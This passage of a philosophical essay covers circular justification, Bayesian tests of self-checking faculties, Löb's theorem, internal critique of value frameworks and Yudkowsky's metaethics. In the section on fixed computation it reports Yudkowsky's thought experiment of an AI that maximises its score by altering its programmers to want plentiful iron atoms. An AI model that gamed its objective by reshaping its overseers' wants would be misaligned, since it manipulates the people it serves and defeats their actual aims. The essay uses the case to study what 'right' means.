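In his essay, Yudkowsky defends circular justification in a different way. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question, though a deep one, and considers how well his brain works, on which sorts of problem, and where it came from. Natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna and not for mathematics, which is a reason for doubt, but selection would quickly have eliminated creatures that expected whatever had never happened before. He has to use his brain to examine all this because he has nothing else to use. Even if he handed the question to a computer, trusting the computer would still be his own decision.

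Yudkowsky accepts examining a basic assumption with all the intelligence one has, even though that intelligence depends on the assumption. He rejects declaring that the assumption needs no justification and that nobody may examine it further, which is the option Albert called dogma. He doesn't expect anyone to justify reasoning to a listener who begins with nothing, because "there is no argument that you can explain to a rock". People also lose their religion by reasoning with the minds they already have.

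Yudkowsky still wants to rule out ordinary circular logic. Suppose a sheet of paper has two sentences on it, "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". If believing the sheet were a way to find the truth, one could learn about the whole universe in a living room with the blinds drawn. But we have no plausible account of how the mass of helium could have influenced what somebody wrote. His explanation of why brains can reason does give an account of how the world influenced them, because creatures that reasoned very badly would have died.

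A text's statement about itself can carry some weight if the text has proved accurate on other matters. Yudkowsky says that if the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had been right about everything else, people should take more seriously its claim to come from God. But any reason to doubt the book is also a reason to doubt what it says about its own reliability.

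In a sequel published two days later, *My Kind of Reflection*, he denies that fitting together is a mark of truth. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will one imaginary map and four copies of it. He also says that someone may use induction to answer "Does induction work?", which is a question about what to expect, but that "because induction works" does not explain why it works. He had reached these views while thinking about an AI that can rewrite its own code, including the part that performs induction. Such an AI would have to assess the change using its current reasoning, and he thinks a philosophy that calls induction unjustifiable would be a bad guide for it.

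He does not have a precise test for telling a good loop from a bad one. In the first essay he says that people should be able to tell them apart "by common sense", and adds that a person who trusts a scrap of paper that reads "Trust me" will call that a reflective loop too. In the sequel he admits that he has not yet formalised the difference. His contrast between open and closed assumptions cannot provide the test, because it concerns the examiner's attitude. A sincere and tireless crystal-gazer could still put every question about crystal-gazing to the crystal ball, so the fault must lie in the check itself.

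### A test in probabilities

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what is wrong with it. Suppose that a faculty, such as eyesight or moral judgment, is either reliable or not, and that it passes some check. How much this should raise one's confidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of passing if the faculty is reliable divided by the chance of passing if it is not. The theorem then says

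odds after passing = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that the faculty is reliable, or odds of 1 to 1. If a reliable faculty would pass 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 30 per cent, the ratio is 3, so a pass raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A reliable faculty would fail 10 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 70 per cent, so a failure lowers the odds to 1 to 7, a probability of 0.125.

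If the faculty would pass whether or not it was reliable, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves confidence in it unchanged. The sheet of paper is an example, since anyone can write "Everything on this sheet is true" above a falsehood as easily as above a truth. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid mocked another example, trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. In general, a pass can strengthen someone's confidence only if a failure would have weakened it. In the numerical example, the chance of a pass is 0.6 before the check, and the average confidence after the check equals the starting confidence, because 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

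People used this idea long before anyone applied it to circular arguments. Europeans once believed that all swans were white because they had never seen any other kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, John Stuart Mill replied that a lack of counterexamples supports a generalisation only if we have reason to think we would have noticed any that existed. Lipton bases his defence of induction on a similar requirement, that in a strong inductive argument the person would not have drawn the conclusion if it had been false. He distinguishes looking up how past predictions turned out, which could reveal a bad record, from what he calls self-certification, which could not, because the person assumes the predictions were correct out of trust in the method that produced them.

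Lipton considers the objection that this is not a real test of induction, because if induction were unreliable, we could learn nothing about the future from a bad record. He replies that it would be enough for a bad record to make people stop believing in induction, even if it didn't make them believe that induction will fail. This reply seems right, though incomplete.

However, the probabilistic test cannot refute the counter-inductors. Their check could also have failed, because by their standards a record of success would have counted against their rule. They disagree with us about how likely each record is if a method is going to work in future, and the test takes those likelihoods as given. It detects empty checks, but it doesn't provide a neutral way to choose priors.

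### A gauge checked against itself

The test also explains a case that has troubled epistemologists since Jonathan Vogel published it in 2000. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge, but she doesn't know it's reliable. She believes whatever it shows. Each time she looks at the dial and sees "full", she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. After many such notes, in which the gauge has always been right, she concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and nearly everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge.

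Vogel was attacking reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Every step Roxanne takes is reliable, so reliabilists seem forced to say that she now knows her gauge is reliable. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable, because they can then use that knowledge to conclude that the source is reliable. He called this the problem of *easy knowledge*. A theory could avoid it by requiring people to know first, without using the source, that the source is reliable, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that requirement brings back the problem of the criterion and seems to leave us with no knowledge at all.

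Likelihoods make Roxanne's mistake clear. She gets her belief about the tank from the gauge, so the two will agree with probability 1 whether the gauge works or has been stuck at "full" for a month. If she instead compared the gauge with the amount of petrol she had to add to fill the tank, she would probably notice if it were faulty.

A source can still provide evidence about itself. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts a witness whom people believe only because he says he is reliable with one who gives a long and detailed testimony. We can reasonably use the detailed testimony to judge how reliable the witness is. Comparing the likelihoods suggests why, since a careless liar will probably contradict himself if he talks for hours but has no chance to if he says only "Trust me."

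Perception is more like the long testimony than like Roxanne's gauge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman observed that if vision erred at random, people would notice because it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, but systematic errors might fit together and go unnoticed. Suppose someone gives a faculty a probability of 0.5 of being reliable, 0.25 of being randomly wrong and 0.25 of being systematically wrong. Suppose also that its results fit together 90 per cent of the time if it is reliable, 10 per cent if it errs at random, and 90 per cent if it errs systematically. When the results fit together, the probability that it is reliable rises to about 0.64, and the probability of random error falls to about 0.04. But the probability of systematic error also rises, to about 0.32, so reliability is still twice as likely as systematic error, as it was before the check.

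### Gödel and Löb

People who discuss self-justification often appeal to two theorems of mathematical logic. Both concern formal systems that contain a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Such a system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

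Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system can prove the statement "if this system can prove *P*, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself. This result is known as Löb's theorem. It follows that a consistent system cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy in general. It can do so only for statements it can prove anyway, where the guarantee adds nothing.

Gödel's result follows when *P* is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Proving "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the system cannot prove 0 = 1, in other words, that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1 and would therefore be inconsistent.

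A system's proof of its own consistency should not reassure even someone who has never heard of these theorems. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement it can express, including the statement that it is consistent. If consistent systems could all prove this too, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the proof would not be evidence either way. But Gödel showed that no consistent system of the kind his theorem covers can prove its own consistency, so finding such a proof would show that the system was inconsistent.

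The comparison with values is useful but limited, because a framework of values is not a list of axioms with fixed rules of proof, so neither theorem applies to it directly. Worley, in a short online post also called *Epistemic Circularity*, claims that no way of knowing can be both complete and consistent. This resembles Gödel's first theorem, but that theorem is about formal systems, and extending it to every way of knowing would need a separate argument. The theorems also concern proof, and evidence can fall well short of proof. Mathematicians have used ordinary arithmetic for centuries without meeting a contradiction, which is some evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system might well have produced one by now. They have also proved its consistency from assumptions that go beyond it, though a doubter can question those assumptions too.

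A consistent framework may still be a bad one, and the pebble-sorters' values could be consistent. The comparison with inconsistent systems shows only that a framework's endorsement is not evidence if a defective framework would produce the same endorsement just as easily.

### Could a moral judgment fail a check?

Induction can pass risky checks because its predictions can turn out false. A counter-inductor who expects no sunrise will be wrong in the morning, whatever they think of the reasoning behind the forecast. It is much less clear what could test the judgment that a bystander ought to save the child on the railway line. Suppose the bystander saves the child, who grows up to be cruel. That counts against the rescue only for someone who already thinks that cruelty is bad and that later effects bear on whether the rescue was right. Schurz's method cannot be applied here, because it needs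 a way to score the candidates that does not depend on already accepting one of them.

Most people feel strongly that compassion matters, but people with the same upbringing and evolutionary history would presumably feel this even if compassion did not matter. Unless there is some reason to think that the feeling depends on the truth, it has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence either way. Yudkowsky's appeal to natural selection is also hard to extend to values. Creatures that were badly wrong about predators died young, but it is not obvious that creatures with mistaken values did.

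Defenders of moral judgment can reply that it often fails checks. A man who believes that foreigners deserve contempt may expect living among them to strengthen this belief, then find after a year that he can no longer hold it. People may give opposite verdicts on the same case when it is described in different words. A judgment may depend on a factual belief that turns out to be false. In each case, moral judgment could have passed the check but failed, so passing would have been some evidence in its favor.

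They can also say that the contrast with induction is exaggerated. Nobody can check a prediction about the sunrise without trusting perception and memory, because someone has to see the sunrise and remember the forecast. Alston's goldfinch example illustrates that no check on perception is wholly independent of perception. If we accept checks on the senses that partly rely on the senses, it seems unfair to reject similar checks on moral judgment.

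The reply is good but restores only part of the analogy. Perception provides checks whose results people with opposed frameworks agree on. Humans, pebble-sorters and counter-inductors would all agree that the sun had risen, but humans and pebble-sorters would agree that a moral judgment had failed only if it failed through inconsistency or a factual mistake.

The pebble-sorters can also point to risky checks, such as the one that Biko's heap of 91 eventually failed. Their record of finding such errors is good evidence that they can tell which heaps are correct, but those checks never tested the belief that correct heaps matter. Human checks go further, because people can also test one value against another. The man who gave up his contempt for foreigners may have done so because it conflicted with his sense of fairness. If the contempt had survived that conflict, it would have gained some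 support, but that support would have come from the rest of his framework. A coherent framework that passes such checks looks better than a muddled one, just as a reliable faculty looked better than one that errs at random, but it doesn't look better than an equally coherent rival.

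## How a framework can fail by its own standards

Suppose people correctly apply their framework of values' own standards to it and find it defective. The framework is then defective whether or not those standards are sound. If they are sound, the defect they found is real. If they are unsound, the standards are themselves a defect, because they are part of the framework. If people instead find nothing wrong, the question stays open, because unsound standards could also give that result. People may therefore be able to refute a framework from within even if nobody can prove one that way.

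A refutation also requires less agreement than a proof. To prove a value to a doubter, a defender needs premises that the doubter accepts, whereas a critic can use the framework's own premises without believing any of them. A human who doesn't care about heaps can still show a pebble-sorter that a heap of 91 is wrong by the pebble-sorters' own standard, because 91 is 7 × 13.

However, an internal refutation shows that a framework has to change, but not which part. Slaveholders who believe that all people are born equal can become consistent by freeing their slaves or by giving up the belief. The American senator John C. Calhoun chose the second in 1848, when he told the Senate that there was no truth in the idea that all men are born free and equal.

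### Losing a faith from within

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky describes the doubts that religious people have while they still believe. They notice that nobody answers their prayers, or the prayers of people who seem worthier, and that the God who consoles them in their hearts cannot tell them the hundredth digit of pi. The story of the world's creation and the damnation of unbelievers makes no sense to them, even on religious premises.

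These doubts are of two kinds. Unanswered prayers conflict with a promise about what will happen, and an outsider could count them too. The second kind is a conflict with a value, as when a believer who holds that God is just, and that it is unjust to punish people for where they were born, has trouble with the eternal punishment of people who never heard the doctrine. This kind of conflict can arise even in a framework that makes no predictions.

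Believers can explain unanswered prayers by saying that God's ways are mysterious. But if they would say this however many prayers went unanswered, they can't count answered prayers as evidence for their faith, because no result would have counted against it.

Yudkowsky adds that religious people still have ordinary human brains, but warns that religion may stop them from using those brains to examine religion itself. Believers hold the standards that defeat the doctrine, such as fairness and respect for evidence, but the doctrine does not always include them. This kind of criticism therefore works best on people who care about more than the doctrine. Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a principle wanting to change it and then re-examine everything with the improved principles. A person who repeats this could end up with values that their younger self would have rejected, even though they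 used only their own standards at each step.

### Traditions in crisis

Whole communities can go through something similar. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre calls the experience an *epistemological crisis* in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (2012, first published in 1977), and he begins with ordinary, individual cases. A man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly, and they suddenly fire him. Another learns that people he thought were close friends have voted to keep him out of their club. Each now has reason to wonder what else he has misread.

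MacIntyre thinks that to end such a crisis, people need a better belief and an understanding of why the old one seemed reasonable and how it misled them, because otherwise they cannot trust their judgment again (Lutz 2019, *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*). MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) applies this to *traditions*, meaning long-running shared inquiries with their own standards of what is rational and just. To resolve a crisis, the members of a tradition must solve the problem that caused it, explain why their earlier views were open to that failure, and fit both into the tradition's longer history. Sometimes they cannot, but members of a rival tradition can both solve the problem and explain why the first group could not. MacIntyre thinks the first group then has reason, by its own standards, to admit that the rival tradition is better. *MacIntyre, Narrative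 Rationality and Faith* uses this account to defend religious commitment against the complaint that relying on authority leaves many competing faiths and no rational way to choose among them.

MacIntyre gives the example of a Scottish tradition that blended Calvinist theology with Renaissance Aristotelianism. Francis Hutcheson, who taught moral philosophy at Glasgow in the early eighteenth century, inherited its moral beliefs but tried to justify them by appeal to human feeling. In MacIntyre's account, Hume then worked out consistently what this justification implied, making reason the servant of the passions and justice a way for people to satisfy their desires to their mutual advantage. In *Whose Justice?*, a review of the book, Richard Bernstein describes MacIntyre as trying to show that the tradition was "subverted from within". The damaging premise came from Hutcheson himself, who had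 replaced the grounds for the old beliefs with new ones that were not guaranteed to support them.

Whether this was a failure depends on which standards count as the tradition's own. Hume's conclusions were a disaster for anyone who cared most about the inherited doctrine, but a follower of Hutcheson who cared more about the appeal to feeling could regard Hume as the tradition's greatest success.

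MacIntyre denies that anyone can compare traditions from a position outside all of them, so the comparison needs somebody who understands both sides. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes his example of a person in Ireland in 1700 who is at home among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. This person has to call the same city Doire Colmcille in one community and Londonderry in the other. They can learn how each community's problems look to the other, but they have no neutral third language for reporting what they learn.

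Surviving a crisis does not prove a tradition true either. Lutz quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that "we are never in a position to claim that now we possess the truth", since people may have overlooked faults that will cause the next crisis. MacIntyre thinks Shakespeare's Hamlet learns this, while Jane Austen's Emma discovers that she was wrong and moves straight on to a new certainty. He complains that philosophers have usually behaved like Emma.

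### When following a rule defeats its aim

People can also defeat the aims of a framework by doing exactly what it requires. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that ordinary morality has this fault. Suppose Ann and Ben have one child each. Each parent can give their own child 1 unit of benefit or give the other's child 2. The table lists the total for Ann's child first, then Ben's.

| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Ann's child |
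|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps her own child** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Ann helps Ben's child** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Ann's child gets 1 unit more if Ann helps her own child, whatever Ben does, and the same goes for Ben and his child. But if both parents follow the rule "put your own child first", each child gets 1 unit, whereas each gets 2 if both break it. So when both follow the rule, they do worse for the children it is meant to favour.

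Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, quotes Parfit's definition of this fault from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A theory is *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, they will achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if nobody had followed it. The problem arises here because the rule gives Ann and Ben different aims. If both wanted the two children to do well, each would help the other's child, because 2 units are better than 1. Parfit (1979), in *Common-Sense Morality Self-Defeating*, holds that theories that give everyone the same aims avoid direct self-defeat by definition, while theories that include special duties to one's own children may not.

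Parfit proposed that people keep their aims but, in cases like this one, each do whatever would best achieve everyone's aims if everyone did it. Ann and Ben should therefore help each other's children, for the sake of their own. This revision covers the ideal case, in which both cooperate. If Ben is going to help his own child anyway and Ann helps Ben's child, her own will get nothing, so she needs a further principle for dealing with people who don't cooperate.

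An egoist could dismiss the argument. Egoism is a theory of what is rational for one person, and each person does better by following it, whatever the others do. Parfit thought the objection more serious for morality, because a morality is supposed to be something people can follow together.

Defenders of the ordinary rule can reply that it was never a means to an end. Perhaps Ann owes her child her own care, not just the most benefit she can arrange. Ben cannot fulfil that duty for her, however much he gives the child, so trading favours with him would not help her fulfil it better. This reply seems good for duties such as comforting a child, but weaker for providing food or medicine, which help the child equally whoever provides them. Parfit's argument works best against people who justify favouring their own children by the good it does the children.

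Parfit distinguished direct self-defeat from cases in which *trying* to achieve an aim makes it harder to achieve. For example, a man who always tries to be as happy as possible may enjoy life less than one who is absorbed in his work. In some such cases, people would achieve a theory's aims better if they believed a different theory. A theory is *self-effacing* if, by its own standard, people should try to believe something else. Suppose a woman thinks the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness. She finds that people who share this view lie whenever lying looks useful, often misjudge the effects, and cause more misery than people who think lying is simply wrong. By her own theory, she should want people, perhaps including herself, to believe that lying is simply wrong.

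This doesn't refute her theory, because believing a truth can have bad effects. Her case differs from that of Lewis's consumer magazine, which rates a competitor above itself. The magazine recommends the competitor as more accurate, while she recommends the other belief only as more useful. Her framework would fail by its own standards if it also included the principle that people must be able to teach the true morality openly. Many people accept that principle, but she could consistently reject it.

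### Beliefs that serve the people who teach them

A person may also distrust a value after learning how they acquired it. Suppose that priests from landowning families teach labourers that the gods gave each family its rank. The labourers grumble, but they accept the teaching and pass it on to their children. Their acceptance seems to count in favour of the hierarchy, unless they accept it only because the landowners have power over them.

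The British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, holds that acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance. He calls this the *critical theory principle*, after a German tradition of social criticism. Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, turns it into a question for those who hold the belief: would they give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it? Applied to the labourers, his argument has four steps:

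1. The labourers believe that the system of ranks is just.
2. They notice that they believe this only because the priests taught them to.
3. The priests' authority comes from the same system, so they are in a sound position to call it just only if it is just.
4. There are good explanations of why the priests believe in their own authority that do not require the system to be just. For example, they benefit from it, and somebody taught it to them too.

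The priests' teaching therefore gives the labourers no reason to think the system just. Williams concludes that the system is unjust, not merely that its justice is in doubt. This step relies on his view that anyone who coerces people and tells them they would be wrong to resist owes them a justification. Once the only justification offered has failed, nothing but coercion remains. The test does not apply when the powerful claim no authority. Williams mentions the helots, whom the Spartans held in servitude and openly regarded as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when they took office. This openness did not make the helots' treatment any better, but the Spartans were not relying on the helots' consent.

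One objection is that the argument commits the *genetic fallacy*, judging a belief by its origin instead of its merits. Williams grants that a belief can be sound even if somebody's power caused it. Teachers have power over schoolchildren, but pupils who found out how they had learned arithmetic would go on believing it. Their teachers had no obvious reason to teach it unless it was likely to be true, and the pupils learned ways to check it. But the labourers know of no other way to find out whether the ranks are just. This answers the objection as it applies to the labourers' reasons for belief, though a belief held for bad reasons may still be true.

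The causal claim is harder to establish. The fact that a belief benefits the powerful doesn't show that their power produced it, and Williams admits that it is hard to decide what "produced" should mean here. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, criticises the common view that oppressed people fail to free themselves only because they misunderstand their own interests. Labourers may instead obey because landowners kill rebels, in which case the test has no acceptance to discredit.

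It is also unclear from what standpoint the labourers should answer Williams's question. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey takes Williams to be asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers' legitimacy if they were not subject to force. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had proposed a similar comparison with what people would agree on in unlimited discussion free of improper power. Williams objected that even a good argument has power over its hearers, and that nobody can say in general, before the discussion, which kinds of power are improper.

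He therefore begins with the labourers' current beliefs and imagines them criticising those beliefs step by step. He concedes that if they judged only by their current beliefs, "almost anything will pass the test", whereas a wholly external standard would make the test uninteresting. A devout labourer might reject the fourth step, saying that the gods gave the priests power so that they could teach the truth. He learned this from the priests too, so any doubt about the priests also applies to this claim. But he will see this as a problem only if he has some standard of evidence that the priests' teaching has not displaced.

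Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the critical theory principle is in tension with Williams's own aim of deriving political norms from practices inherent in political life. *Against Realist Ideology Critique* belongs to a wider dispute about whether people can criticise an ideology without moral premises. Williams's argument does seem to need the moral premise that power alone cannot justify its own use. If both rulers and subjects believed that strength gives a right to rule, they could learn exactly how they came to believe it and go on believing it.

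The critics' values also have a history. *Theories of Ideology* discusses the worry that, if ideologies are all-encompassing, the critics are inside one too. State schools in liberal democracies teach children that liberal democracy is legitimate, so the critics should ask Williams's question about that belief as well.

### Pebble-sorters who pass

The old belief in heaps of 91 would do badly on these tests, but the pebble-sorters' belief that correct heaps matter could do much better. It need not involve any false promise about the world. If they all want correct heaps to exist, no matter who builds them, they share an aim and cannot defeat one another's aims the way Ann and Ben do. And if no ruling group invented the passion for its own benefit, learning the passion's history need not make them give it up.

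Pebble-sorters who passed all three tests could answer anyone who accused them of breaking their own rules, so a critic would need a standard they do not share. But passing the tests is easier for people with fewer values. The pebble-sorters have only one basic value, so it cannot conflict with another, and a creature that valued nothing could not fail at all. People who value kindness, loyalty, freedom and honesty constantly face conflicts among them, and could avoid many by caring about fewer things. Calhoun removed a contradiction by rejecting equality. Most people today would say that this made his values worse, but to explain why, they would have to appeal to equality or some other value that condemns slavery.

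## Yudkowsky's answer: "right" names our own standard

The pebble-sorters value only correct heaps, and a critic may be unable to fault them by their own standards. Most people would still think it wrong for them to leave a child on a railway line while they finish a heap of 7. Yudkowsky agrees that leaving the child is wrong, but he denies that the pebble-sorters think otherwise. In his view, they have no opinion about what is right, because their word "correct" names a different standard from our word "right".

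### One-place and two-place "right"

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky treats words like "sexy" as functions, which take inputs and return an answer. A *two-place* function takes a judge and the thing judged, so its answer can change with the judge. A *one-place* function has one particular taste built into it and takes only the thing judged. "Right" could work in either way:

- right(person, act) looks up the person's values and applies them to the act;
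- right(act) applies one fixed set of values, whoever is acting or judging.

Suppose a pill makes a man want to kill people, so that he comes to think killing is right. Whether what he does next is right depends on which of the two readings we use.

| | Killing before the pill | Killing after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| **right(the man, killing)** | wrong | right |
| **right(killing)** | wrong | wrong |

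Yudkowsky chooses the one-place reading because it explains why hardly anyone thinks a pill could make murder acceptable. A man who took the pill might well kill, but something other than morality would then be controlling him.

The fixed set of values includes whether people survive, whether they are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much more. Yudkowsky also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind. Nobody could write all of this down, but he thinks people can use a standard without being able to state it. He imagines a mind that automatically sees the remainder when the number of objects in a group is divided by 5. To this mind, 17 objects look like 2 objects, though it may never have heard of division. It would be mistaken if it thought the remainder was a physical feature of the group, like electric charge, but the remainder really is 2. He thinks rightness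 is this kind of property, one that our brains compute rather than a separate ingredient of the world.

He came to this view partly through a problem in designing AI, which he describes in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). Suppose programmers tell a machine to do what they want, and it scores outcomes by multiplying how much of a thing exists by how strongly they want it. If what they want now is scarce, the machine gets the highest score by altering them to strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. The programmers would not now call that a good future, so they must be judging futures by something other than whether people will get whatever they want at the time.

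Yudkowsky compares this with two calculators. An ordinary one computes the sum of 2 and 3, and can give the wrong answer if it is faulty. The other computes "whatever this calculator displays when someone presses 2 + 3", so it would be correct whether it displayed 5 or 900. If "right" meant "whatever I decide to do", people would be like the second calculator and could never make a moral mistake.

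The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's position as "'I should X' means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed". Yudkowsky rejects this because he takes "should" to be about saving people and giving them better lives, not about his own attempts. The two views do differ, but less than they appear to, because Yudkowsky's standard includes the arguments that would persuade him.

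### Dividing a pie

Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie in the woods that none of them baked or owns. He says a third each is fair, even if one of them is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, because "fair" does not mean "what everyone present would call fair".

In 2012 he returned to the example and gave the three people names. Zaire wants the whole pie and Yancy wants to divide it equally. Xannon thinks a fair division takes everyone's idea of fairness equally into account. Yudkowsky objects that it is circular to define fairness as what people think is fair.

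The arithmetic supports him. Suppose that Xannon's rule means averaging all three proposals, including Xannon's own, which is that same average. Zaire proposes a share of 1 for himself and Yancy proposes that he get 1/3, so his share *s* has to satisfy

*s* = (1 + 1/3 + *s*)/3,

which gives *s* = 2/3. The other two get 1/6 each, so Zaire has doubled his share by asking for more. If all three people held Xannon's view, the equation would be *s* = (*s* + *s* + *s*)/3, which is true whatever *s* is. The rule would then approve of every division, just as the second calculator approves of every answer. Somebody has to start with an idea of fairness that is not about other people's ideas of fairness.

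However, this shows only that "fair" needs some content, not that equal division is the right one, since "Zaire gets everything" is also a definite rule. Yudkowsky expects most humans to share the intuition that favours equal division, and he thinks many of their moral disputes would shrink if they knew more and thought longer. He makes no such prediction about psychopaths, or about minds that no moral argument could move.

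### "h-right" and "p-right"

The one-place reading allows a separate function for each standard. We can call an act *h-right* if it meets the human standard and *p-right* if it meets the pebble-sorters'. Splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is p-right, because 38 is composite and 19 is prime, but it is pointless by the human standard. Rescuing a child is h-right, but it is pointless by the pebble-sorters' standard unless the child will grow up to sort pebbles. A well-informed human and a well-informed pebble-sorter would agree on all of these statements.

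This is why Yudkowsky says the two species do not disagree about what is right. He also says, quite seriously, that humans are better than pebble-sorters, because humans care about the lives of creatures that can feel. He grants that pebble-sorters are p-better than humans but sees no reason to care about being p-better.

He therefore rejects the label "relativist". He says killing is wrong whoever does it, whereas a relativist might say it is wrong for us and right for the man who took the pill. The prefix "h-" can obscure this, because it suggests that human approval makes an act right. Yudkowsky says he sides with the human standard because it is right, not because it is human.

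But in that sentence "right" means "h-right", so he is siding with the human standard because it meets the human standard, and a pebble-sorter could likewise side with the other standard because it is p-right. Yudkowsky accepts this. He thinks that what counts as a reason, including a reason to prefer our standard, is also part of that standard.

### The moral loop

Yudkowsky calls this a "justificational strange loop" and says he cannot see how to avoid it. As in his defence of reasoning, people have to examine their brains with their brains. Even their doubts, such as the complaint that human beings are not very nice, come from their brains rather than from the universe outside them.

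Yudkowsky insists that the loop does not include a rule telling people to trust their moral intuitions. He considers someone who says, "Interracial marriage disgusts me, and that is my moral intuition." This person *mentions* an intuition as if having it settled the matter. Yudkowsky replies by *using* his own intuitions, arguing that the marriage hurts nobody if both partners consent. He does not add that he has an intuition about consent and that everyone must obey intuitions. The person then has to weigh the disgust against everything else they value, and those other values may outweigh it.

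This makes his loop better than Roxanne's trust in her fuel gauge, because a particular moral belief can fail. But if "right" names whatever basic standard a speaker has, then all speakers will find that their own standard is right, so by the test of likelihoods this result is no evidence for the standard as a whole. Yudkowsky could reply that he never offered it as evidence. On his account, "our standard is right" is an identity, like "4 = 4", and needs no evidence.

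### Moore's open question

In 1903, the British philosopher G. E. Moore gave a reason to doubt identities of this kind, now called the *open question argument*. Suppose someone defines "good" as "pleasant". A person who understands both words can still ask, "This is pleasant, but is it good?", but nobody who understands the words can seriously ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the question would stay open for any natural property put in place of pleasantness, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

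One common reply is that a question can be open even if the two terms name the same thing. People had to discover that water is H₂O, and someone who knows no chemistry can still wonder whether it is. Yudkowsky similarly argues that "that big function" and "right" refer to the same computation by different routes, and that nobody can see this because nobody can print the computation out. To someone with perfect knowledge of both, the question would be whether A is A. He thinks this also explains why "Why is happiness good?" is so hard to answer. Happiness is one of the things on the standard's list, so the question is like "Why does 4 = 4?" rather than "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?"

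This explains well why the question would feel open even if Yudkowsky were right. It gives no independent reason to think he is right, because the question would also feel open if Moore were correct. It also does not seem to explain how someone could suppose that a complete description of their own standard exists, without knowing what is in it, and still wonder whether that standard is the right one.

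### Chappell's reading

The philosopher Richard Chappell turned this doubt into an objection during an online discussion in 2011. He began by restating the theory in terms from the philosophy of language. A *rigid designator* is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Benjamin Franklin" is usually thought to be one, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because somebody else could have invented them.

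On Chappell's reading, "right" rigidly picks out certain goods, such as survival, happiness and freedom, because the speaker values them, or would after suitable idealization. The speaker's values fix what the word refers to, but the word doesn't refer to those values. In the same way, English speakers settled what "water" refers to, but a sentence about water is not about English speakers. If Chappell took the pill and announced "Murder is right", he would be speaking a slightly different language. His sentence would be true in that language and would not contradict what he says now.

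Chappell thinks the theory improves on the simple view that "right" means "what I want", but he makes three objections to it:

1. People can disagree about basic moral questions, and the theory leaves no room for this.
2. It lets people know, without any investigation, that their basic values are right.
3. If morality is objective, preferences should not even help to settle what "right" refers to.

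To illustrate the first objection, he imagines that Jane is in favour of abortion and Bob opposes it, and that no further information or argument would change either's mind. If each person's values fix what "ought" means when that person says it, their dispute is like one person saying "I am tall" and another replying "No, I am not tall". But Jane and Bob seem to contradict each other. Other participants replied that humans share most of their underlying values and don't know exactly what those values are, so Jane or Bob could be wrong about what their shared standard implies. This accounts for many real disputes, perhaps including Jane and Bob's. Chappell answered that it allows for more ordinary disagreement but still rules out disagreement between people who have made no mistakes and whose basic values differ.

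The replies to the second objection have the same limit. People are often wrong about their own values, so no one can be sure that loyalty, say, is among them. Chappell objects that they could still be sure that their basic values are right, *whatever those values turn out to be*. Every possible mind, including a pebble-sorter's, could be equally sure of its own basic standard, so this assurance is worth very little.

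A participant answered the third objection by arguing that minds are the only source of information about morality in the universe, so morality must involve preferences somehow. Chappell replied that this argument supports *error theory* equally well. Error theory is the view that all moral claims are false because they assert objective moral facts, which don't exist. He compared saying that morality exists "as a computation" with saying that the tooth fairy exists "as one's mother". The comparison is fair if people who call an act wrong mean that it is wrong for every possible mind. Yudkowsky thinks they are mainly talking about things like suffering and freedom, which certainly exist.

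### Logic without a tablet

Yudkowsky tried again in 2012 to explain how morality could be real without being a physical thing. In one of Terry Pratchett's novels, Death says that if you ground the universe to powder and sieved it, you would not find one atom of justice. Yudkowsky replies that if you put 2 apples and 3 apples on a table and ground up the table, you would not find the number 6 either, but 2 times 3 would still be 6.

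He then imagines a stone tablet that lists what is right. Neither rewriting the tablet nor any other physical change would make it right to kill babies. He infers that moral truths are more like logical truths than like facts about tablets. But no change to a tablet would make 91 prime either, so the pebble-sorters' standard is as independent of tablets as ours. The argument supports the one-place reading for both standards without favouring either.

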